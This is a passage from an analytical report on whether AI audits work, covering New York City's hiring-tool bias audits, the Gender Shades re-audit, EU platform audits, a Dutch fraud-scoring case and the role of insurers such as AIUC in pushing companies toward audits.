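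If the federal testing framework is a licensing system, it lacks the usual protections for applicants, who can normally see the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Federal testing is also no substitute for an audit because of this secrecy. The government may learn a great deal about a model's dangers, but nobody else can tell what it checked without published criteria or conclusions.

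### Are audit mandates premature?

California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Industry groups have raised objections.

Industry groups say that the standards are immature. The California Chamber of Commerce called a proposed registry of AI auditors "premature" at a hearing in July 2025, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, told Illinois legislators that AI had no recognised audit standards or certified auditors, according to the blog anintent. After the Illinois law passed, MLex reported that lobbyists still saw uncertainty about how it would work and planned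 to seek changes before it took effect.

Supporters can reply that few people will write standards for audits that nobody has to buy. Illinois gave developers and auditors almost 18 months to prepare, and California gave auditors more than two years. The US accounting rules of 1941 also show that a mandate can come before the written standard.

In most of the Illinois audit, auditors check whether a company kept its promises, which they can do without a general standard of safety. The objection is stronger where they must judge whether a company's claim about catastrophic risk is misleading. There, a signed report might give the public more confidence than the evidence supports. Illinois could reduce this problem by requiring auditors to state their level of assurance, which the Act does not do.

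The shortage of auditors is a more practical objection, and it matters more when a law covers more companies. Suppose ten developers meet the Illinois thresholds and each audit takes ten people four months. That is 400 person-months of work, or about 33 full-time auditors for a year. This looks manageable, since a few hundred people already assess frontier AI. But Illinois developers cannot simply hire the staff of a government institute, and other assessors may not want to work for a developer or may have a financial interest in one. A law that required equally deep audits of every hiring tool would be impossible to carry out.

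Companies also complain about conflicting state rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Skadden, describes an "emerging patchwork". But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the laws for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois share nearly identical definitions and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed having states agree on a common standard before Congress does, which it calls "reverse federalism".

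Legislators have also tried to limit duplication. Illinois prevents its cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and it would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if that rule required equivalent audits and incident reports. California's SB 813 requires the agency to accept existing audit reports that meet its requirements. California allows 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours elsewhere, but a company can satisfy both rules by meeting the shorter deadline. The laws would differ more if California adopted AB 1's lower computing threshold and embedded evaluators while Illinois kept its annual audit.

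Congress could override the state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If Congress passed it in 2027 and it covered the Illinois Act, developers could avoid the compulsory audits until 2030.

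## Have audits changed what companies do?

Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, so the evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from older schemes, mainly for hiring tools and online platforms.

An audit can succeed at three stages: the auditor finds a problem, the company changes the system, and fewer people suffer harm. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. An auditor may report that a job-interview program marks down people who stammer, and the vendor may do nothing about it. Even if the vendor corrects the program, recruiters may go on rejecting the same applicants. Researchers know most about the first stage because they can read published audits. They can seldom see what a company changed, and almost never whether the change reduced harm.

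### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Suppose 20 vendors of hiring tools volunteer for audits, and over the next year the average gap between the rates at which their tools select men and women falls from 12 percentage points to 8. The audits may have caused the drop, but the vendors may also have been about to fix their tools anyway. Some may have volunteered after an unusually bad result, which is often followed by a better one even if nobody does anything. All vendors, audited or not, may also have switched to better language models that year. If the gap at 20 vendors without audits also fell by 4 points, from 14 to 10, the audits may have had no effect.

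Comparing audited vendors with unaudited ones controls for industry-wide trends, but vendors that volunteer for audits may still differ from those that don't. Random assignment solves this problem, as it did in the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits. Nobody has yet published a comparable experiment on AI audits.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, for any automated tool that makes or largely determines hiring or promotion decisions. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Researchers have studied the law closely because it was the first to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

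The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. US regulators have usually treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors calculate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They do not have to look at age or disability, so an audit of the interview program could leave out applicants with a speech impairment.

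Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 can publish the figure and keep using the tool unchanged, though other discrimination laws still apply. Publication was supposed to lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to buy fairer ones. But a rejected applicant or a federal agency could also use the published ratio as evidence against the employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that lawyers may therefore advise an employer that hiding a bad audit is less risky than publishing it.

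### Why a missing audit need not be a breach

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits published by 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University students, so other parts of the job market may differ.

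The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer that rejects everyone who scores below 50 on an interview program needs an audit, but one that uses the same program and gives the score the same weight as the CV and a recruiter's opinion does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it uses the tool.

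An employer without a visible audit may also use no such tool, may have posted the audit where the students did not find it, or may have broken the law by ignoring the requirement or hiding the result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Because of it, outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many break the law.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said Local Law 144 did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) points to a similar reaction among other employers. This does not necessarily help applicants, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

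### What the published audits contain

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, nine (about 2%) were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

The two results are compatible because one concerns individual ratios and the other concerns whole audits. The 13 distinct reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one such ratio (1 − 0.977³⁰). An employer can therefore truthfully say that nearly all its ratios are acceptable even when its audit shows a possible violation.

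The published audits may also be the favourable ones. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, most of them auditors. Some said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

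In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. This missing information can change the ratio an audit reports. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45 of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.08.

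Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the unlikely worst case that all these applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

An auditor can use test data if the employer has too few real applicants, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so the audit could not have found bias in the tool.

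Employers can also pool their data with others that use the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooling can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If all four groups are the same size, the pooled selection rate is 45% for both races. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

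The median can be just as misleading. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio is again 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

None of this evidence shows whether bias has fallen. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period, while others added recent applicants. Without version numbers, readers could not tell whether a better ratio meant the vendor had improved the tool.

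### What auditors saw

The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed often struggled to get data. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, and the law does not require vendors to cooperate. Some auditors faced non-disclosure agreements between the vendor and the employer. One pointed out that the city gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily choose applicants who "would give stellar results". Another auditor's client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female.

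Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits, but some auditors saw changes inside companies. One said the law had made clients think about responsible AI and write a single document describing their systems, and another said such a document encouraged staff to express views on how the company used AI. These accounts are the best sign that the law reached the second stage, but they come from people who sell audits and related advice, and they concern companies' procedures more than their tools.

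### Who enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. To complain, an applicant would have to know that the employer had used a tool, that the law covered this use and that the audit was missing. The department received very few complaints, and as of 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years enforcing New York City's AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found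 at least 17 possible problems in the same material. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask companies to demonstrate their tools.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) likewise warns employers not to mistake quiet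 enforcement for low risk. Repeating the students' search would show whether more employers now publish audits.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows parts of New York's but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when judging discrimination claims, which gives employers a reason to test their tools and keep the results. Under New York's law, an employer with bad results has a reason to hide them.

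### Naming the companies

The best-known evidence that an audit changed a product comes from researchers who had no legal mandate and no contract with the companies. The Gender Shades audit of 2018 named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three companies' facial analysis products with the same photographs. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in 2019. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

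| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit (2017 tests) | Re-audit (August 2018) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions by the re-audit, and each version had a lower error rate than the systems of the two companies audited for the first time. The simplest explanation is that public embarrassment made the companies fix a problem that anyone could measure again.

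The improvements have other possible explanations. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The named companies may already have been working on better versions, since facial analysis was improving quickly at the time. Their largest gains were for darker-skinned women, but that group also had the most room for improvement. They could also have tuned their products for photographs like those in the test, which showed members of parliament in good light. With only five companies, researchers cannot separate these explanations, though the size and timing of the improvements make it hard to believe that the audit played no part.

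Amazon disputed the re-audit's methods and relevance. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, it suspended police use of its facial recognition software. IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition business that month, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a federal law governing it. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but the protests were the more immediate cause of these decisions.

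Lower error rates may not reduce harm. The audits measured how often a product guessed a person's gender correctly, which is weak evidence of how often the police arrest the wrong person. More buyers may also want to use a product for surveillance if it is more accurate.

### Europe's platform audits

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether they comply with the Act, including its rules on content moderation, advertising and the algorithms that recommend posts. The company chooses and pays the auditor, usually a large accounting or consulting firm, and publishes the report. If the auditor finds failures, the company must also publish its response to the recommendations.

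The first round of reports came out in late 2024. Of the 19 platforms, 18 received an adverse or qualified overall opinion (Compact, *From regulation to reality*). The exception was Wikipedia (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). These auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them, unlike most auditors under Gujarat's old system.

A single serious failure can spoil an overall opinion, so the individual findings were milder. KPMG (2026) compared the auditors' opinions in the first two rounds:

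| Opinion | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The fall in negative opinions may mean that platforms corrected their failures, that auditors became more lenient, or that some platforms replaced strict auditors. Each column also adds up to 100%, so the figures leave out any opinions that auditors withheld. Auditors have been reluctant to judge obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, which are often the most contested ones. If an auditor gave a negative opinion in the first round and withheld one in the second, the share of negative opinions would fall without any change at the platform.

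X, formerly Twitter, replaced its auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO between the two rounds of audits. FTI had criticised the company even on matters under investigation. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) interprets the change as a way to avoid carrying out FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, but FTI's loss of the client could still discourage other auditors from writing similar reports.

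In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included misleading blue check marks and poor access to data for researchers. It had opened its investigation in December 2023, months before the first audit was finished, so the audit did not prompt the case.

The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the auditors for leaving gaps, avoiding questions about what the law means and failing to assess systemic risks in depth, especially those from recommendation algorithms. In some cases, the platform had set its own benchmark for compliance. An auditor who accepts a platform's definition of adequate child protection, for example, can only check whether the platform met that definition.

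Researchers still cannot say whether the audits make platforms safer. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined what the audit reports said about profiling children, recommendation algorithms and targeted advertising, and wrote that little was known about how well such audits ensure compliance. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compares the platforms' own risk assessments from the first two rounds and calls for platforms to publish metrics that would let outsiders check whether their safeguards work.

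### A Dutch case that ended in compensation

The clearest case of people receiving redress for harm involved DUO, the public agency that runs student finance in the Netherlands. DUO used an algorithm to help choose which students to check for grant fraud. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to younger students, to those in vocational education and to those who said they had moved out but lived near their parents. In 2023, journalists reported that most of the students accused of fraud had a migration background, and the agency stopped using the algorithm.

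Outside investigators then tested whether the selection had been biased. The government apologised in 2024 and later set aside €61 million to compensate about 10,000 students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes one of the audits. The auditors gave ministers measurements that were hard to dismiss, although they did not discover the problem and the algorithm was already out of use. The government knew whom to repay because DUO had records of whom it had checked, but there are no equivalent records for New York's rejected applicants.

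### No measurements for frontier developers

No study has measured whether audits make frontier developers safer, but individual companies have made changes after reviews. Anthropic revised its sabotage reports in response to METR's questions, and OpenAI extended its internal monitoring after METR reported gaps. These examples are more convincing than a general before-and-after comparison because each change followed a specific criticism. Both companies had agreed to the reviews, however, and nobody knows whether the changes prevented any harm.

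Even a perfectly designed experiment would provide only limited evidence with so few companies. Suppose researchers chose three of six frontier developers at random for audits, and a year later exactly those three had improved their safeguards. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if those three would have improved anyway, there was a 1 in 20 chance of choosing them. The best possible result would only just reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether audits work, so researchers would have to measure something else, such as how quickly a company fixes known weaknesses.

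Hiring tools are far easier to study. New York City could choose at random which employers to inspect first, then compare them with those still waiting. If 5% of employers published an audit without an inspection and 10% did so after one, a study with about 430 employers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Inspectors could also test the tools before and after inspection to see whether employers had done more than publish an audit.

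### Features that go with effect

The facial analysis companies' error rates were published by name, and anyone with the same photographs could check whether they had fallen. Audits under Local Law 144 also produce a number, but the law sets no passing score, and the audits name the employer even though the vendor usually controls the model. The European audits name the company that controls the system, but their criteria are often vague or set by the platform. These differences are consistent with the results, but there are only a handful of cases, and audits that change nothing attract less attention.

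Publishing an audit seems to matter mostly because it gets the results to someone who can act on them. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution even though their audit reports went to a regulator and not to the public. In New York, audits were published, but the applicants they were meant to help mostly didn't read them. Microsoft and IBM had to worry about customers and reporters, and DUO about a minister. The main feature the Illinois audits will lack is a clear criterion.

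## Can insurers make companies audit their AI?

An insurer that has agreed to pay for the harm an AI system causes has a reason to read the system's audit and can act on it. The Institute for Law & AI lists insurers' usual tools: making safety standards a condition of cover, charging safer clients less, auditing or monitoring clients, and refusing to pay those who broke the policy's terms.

Insurance also makes clients less careful, because the insurer will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it with a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the client must pay.

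### When an audit pays for itself

Suppose the vendor of the interview program has a 2% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that costs $5 million. The average cost is $100,000 a year, and an insurer that adds 40% for expenses and profit charges $140,000. An audit and the resulting repairs cost $30,000 a year and halve the chance of losing a lawsuit. The premium falls to $70,000, so the vendor saves $40,000 a year after paying for the audit and repairs.

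In general, an audit pays for itself if

*dP* > *A*

where *P* is the premium without an audit, *d* is the discount as a share of that premium, and *A* is the cost of the audit and repairs. The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Premium without audit | Discount | Cost of audit | Vendor's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | $140,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| A lawsuit would cost only $1 million | $28,000 | $14,000 | $30,000 | −$16,000 |
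| The insurer doubts the audit and gives 10% off | $140,000 | $14,000 | $30,000 | −$16,000 |
| The audit costs as much as a cheap AAL-1 audit | $140,000 | $70,000 | $300,000 | −$230,000 |

The third case matters most for auditors. An insurer that cannot tell a thorough audit from a lenient one has no reason to give a large discount for either.

The discount also reflects only the harm that leads to claims. If nine in ten wrongly rejected applicants never find out what happened, the insurer will never pay those nine and gains nothing by protecting them.

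### Private regulation or damage control

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) made the best-known case for insurers as regulators. They argue that in several areas private insurers are better than governments at collecting the information needed to set safety standards and check who meets them. In a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators "are not paid for performance", whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

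American anaesthetists provide one of the better examples. In the 1980s, their professional society began a study of closed malpractice claims, which it could do only with insurers' files. Many of the worst injuries involved breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught. Monitoring soon became standard, and deaths and premiums both fell.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think such cases are uncommon. Their central objection is that insurers mostly reduce risk that insurance itself has added. Suppose a company without insurance has a 2% chance of an accident each year. Once it buys cover, it grows careless and the chance rises to 3%. The insurer then demands an audit, which brings the chance down to 2.5%. The insurer can truthfully advertise that its audit cuts accidents, but an accident is still more likely than if the company had never bought insurance.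 Ben-Shahar and Logue are right only where insurers bring the risk below its level without insurance, which is 2% in this example.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples of insurance succeeding and failing as a form of regulation. Insurers have enforced private safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws. They have also charged too little to win customers, and encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. Trout concludes that insurance can reduce harm most for rare catastrophes that hurt third parties, because customers already punish companies for everyday product failures. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the paper.

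### What cyber insurance did for security

Insurers have sold cover against hacking since the late 1990s, and for about two decades they did little to change their clients' security habits. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the RAND Corporation studied the policies and pricing rules that US insurers had filed with state regulators. They found in 2019 that some insurers charged a flat rate or based the price mainly on a client's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted it for security measures. RUSI concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had struggled to improve security in practice.

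Ransomware attacks then made bad underwriting expensive. In the last quarter of 2021, US prices for cyber insurance were 130% higher than a year earlier, according to the broker Marsh. Insurers began to turn away companies without basic protections, especially multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many companies adopted it to keep their cover. Governments and software makers were pressing for it at the same time, so it is not known how much of the change insurers caused.

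Insurers pushed hardest for multi-factor authentication, but it may not have been the most useful measure. In 2023, Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later incidents. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off functions they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Companies that used multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely to. These are correlations, and careful companies probably take many precautions at once, but an insurer could not have made even this comparison without years of claims.

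Insurance has also made it harder to learn from attacks. In a 2023 article based on more than 60 interviews, Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods reported that after a breach, insurers often send the client to a lawyer first. The lawyer then directs the technical investigation and may tell the experts not to write a full report, because opponents could use it in court. As a result, the insurer may not find out which safeguard failed. An AI insurer that did the same would weaken the audit trail it needs to set its prices.

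### Exclusions came first

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for a chatbot's mistake without having priced that risk. The industry calls this "silent" cover. In 2025, the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professional firms and managers of employee benefits. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion applies to almost any use or development of AI, and even to failing to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

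In January 2026, the data company Verisk released three standard exclusions for general liability policies, the basic cover most US businesses buy. The widest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any trained system able to create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. If a customer is hurt after a shop's chatbot gives them wrong instructions for a gas heater, the insurer could refuse to pay.

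*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents by April. By the middle of the year, a review of state filings counted 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. A filing lets an insurer add the exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it. In July, neither the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin nor the Verisk executive who helped write the forms could tell Insurance Journal how many insurers were using the forms. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies by November.

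Once an insurer excludes harm caused by AI, it no longer has a reason to inspect the system, because it won't pay for the harm. This is nearly the opposite of what advocates of audits hoped for. Verisk's executive defends exclusions by arguing that without them, insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. McMullin expects some insurers to see a business opportunity and charge extra to cover AI risk instead.

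Specialist cover is growing alongside the exclusions. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reports that in September the insurer CFC explicitly extended its intellectual property policy to AI. *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) finds that dedicated policies are gaining ground, though much of the risk is still spread across several older kinds of policy. But in August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no "admitted" product, one approved by state regulators, to replace what the exclusions remove.

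In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally says that most companies have not bought AI-specific cover and that many have lost their old cover without noticing. She also says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells underwriters the evidence to price AI risk, so she gains if they believe her. If the figure is even roughly right, insurers cannot reuse the questionnaires they took two decades to develop.

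### A certificate with insurance attached

AIUC has gone furthest in linking insurance to audits. Rune Kvist, formerly of Anthropic, and two co-founders launched it in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. The company wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. At launch, it said the price and availability of its cover depend directly on audit results (Insurance Journal, *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed*, 2025).

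A vendor that wants the certificate hires an AIUC-accredited auditor, who collects evidence and writes a report once a year. AIUC runs the technical tests and repeats them every quarter. The voice-software company ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories before it obtained cover. In August 2026, Lovable, whose software lets people build programs by describing them, became the first coding-agent platform to earn the certificate. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standard has 51 requirements and that customers of a certified agent get cover through Lloyd's of London.

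Most of these details come from AIUC or from companies that display its certificate. None of the parties has published data on insurance claims or losses that would show whether certified agents cause less harm.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, an outside security specialist, notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor picks its own auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

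AIUC's founders answer that, unlike the rating agencies, they would lose money on a bad agent. How much they would lose depends on who pays the claims. According to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), AIUC works with large insurers that provide the policies. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC could earn more by certifying a risky agent than it would lose when the agent failed. The insurers could protect themselves by making AIUC pay a fixed share of every claim. Either way, AIUC has a financial stake in the results of its tests, so they are not strictly independent. METR is also linked to AIUC through Rajiv Dattani, an AIUC co-founder who sits on METR's board.

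### Why AI is hard to price

Insurers have few past AI losses to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers 300 similar companies for a year and none makes a large claim. By the formula for clean tests, the yearly chance of such a claim could still be as high as 1%. If a claim would cost $10 million, the fair yearly premium per client is between almost nothing and $100,000. By the time the insurer has narrowed that range, its clients will be using different models.

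An underwriter can make up for some of this by running an AI agent 5,000 times in tests, which would be far too expensive to do with ships. Tests help to estimate how often an agent fails but provide little information about how much a failure will cost or who will sue. Agents also act with less supervision than older software. The broker Lockton warns that this could change how insurers assess and price the risk (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

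Many customers also depend on the same few models. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, $20 million would cover its claims in all but about one year in 600. Now suppose that all 1,000 clients use one model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it causes every client to lose $1 million. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it owes $1 billion in a year when that happens. Auditing each client's own safeguards would do little to reduce this risk, because the flaw is in the model. The insurer would need an audit of the developer, which may not be its client.

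The cause of a loss can be just as hard to establish. When the hiring agent rejected twelve people because a database had stored missing scores as zeros, the employer, the database vendor and the agent's maker could each have blamed the others, and so could their insurers. Falco and colleagues suggest a "chain of custody" in which everyone who works on a system is both insured and accredited. This is easier to imagine for cars and the garages that repair them than for software that many companies update without telling each other.

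### Users and makers of AI

Businesses that use AI are fairly ordinary clients for insurers, because there are many of them and most of their losses fit within a policy's limit. Brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen by 2025, such as false statements by chatbots, though Trout warned that this could change quickly if insurers widely adopted exclusions.

There are only a few frontier developers, and a single claim against one can be very large. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said that figure was too high. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a copyright suit by authors.

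A catastrophe would cost far more. Trout finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payout on each claim. He estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage on the commercial market. Most of the harms that frontier audits concentrate on are therefore uninsured, so insurers have little reason to ask for those audits.

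### Compulsory cover and the nuclear model

Trout proposes that governments legally require a few major developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. Developers could not meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it covers, because they would then be inspecting themselves. He argues against a broad requirement for everyday AI risks, where he finds little sign that the insurance market is failing.

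US nuclear power has worked in a similar way since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site must carry $500 million of private cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, whoever was at fault. With around 95 reactors, this adds about $15 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that total, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining costs.

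Each nuclear operator would have to pay for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects all of them, and their mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. This is the closest thing to the arrangement Falco and colleagues had in mind. But the operators also faced a federal regulator that could shut them down, so insurance alone did not produce the inspections.

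A pool would be harder to build for AI. To cover a $20 billion disaster with the same first layer, six developers would each have to promise $3.25 billion, about twenty times the share for one reactor. Some could afford that, but a young company might be bankrupt by the time payment was due. A mutual owned by six competitors might also be lenient with all of them, or use its rules to keep out a seventh developer.

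Trout considers the objections that nobody can price these risks, that insurers would gain a powerful lobby, and that compulsory insurance would crowd out direct regulation. The pricing objection is serious, because a premium that is little more than a guess gives a developer no reason to choose one safeguard over another. But an insurer can require inspections without knowing the exact odds, as the first insurers of nuclear plants had to do. The objection about crowding out regulation is harder to dismiss, because legislators who have just created an insurance scheme may think they have dealt with the problem.

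Government backing can also weaken the incentive to be safer. A cap on liability acts as a subsidy, because the public bears the largest losses without charging for them. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to share large losses without collecting a premium in advance, so the backing itself offers no discount for being safer. Trout suggests that the government should instead charge developers risk-based premiums for the losses that private insurers cannot cover. Officials would then need much the same audits as an insurer, and they would have to be willing to charge a politically important company more than its rivals.

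### The prediction of 2021

Falco and colleagues predicted that independent audits would spread if insurers demanded them. They also expected insurers to require certificates for some policies, such as those covering a fleet of self-driving vehicles.

Five years later, AIUC's certificate is close to what they described, but it operates on a small scale and comes from a company that is not fully independent. The large insurers have mostly excluded the risk instead, which is cheaper. There is little sign that any of them requires an independent AI audit before selling ordinary business cover.

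This could still change. Insurers excluded hacking from general policies before they sold much separate cover for it, and Fenwick, a law firm, sees AI following a similar path. But cyber insurers imposed strict requirements only after heavy losses. The prediction also assumed that companies could not do without the cover. A company that has lost its AI cover can carry on as before, perhaps without knowing it has lost it, unless a customer, a lender or a law requires insurance. Lovable sought its certificate largely to satisfy its corporate customers' purchasing departments.

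## Can courts make companies audit their AI?

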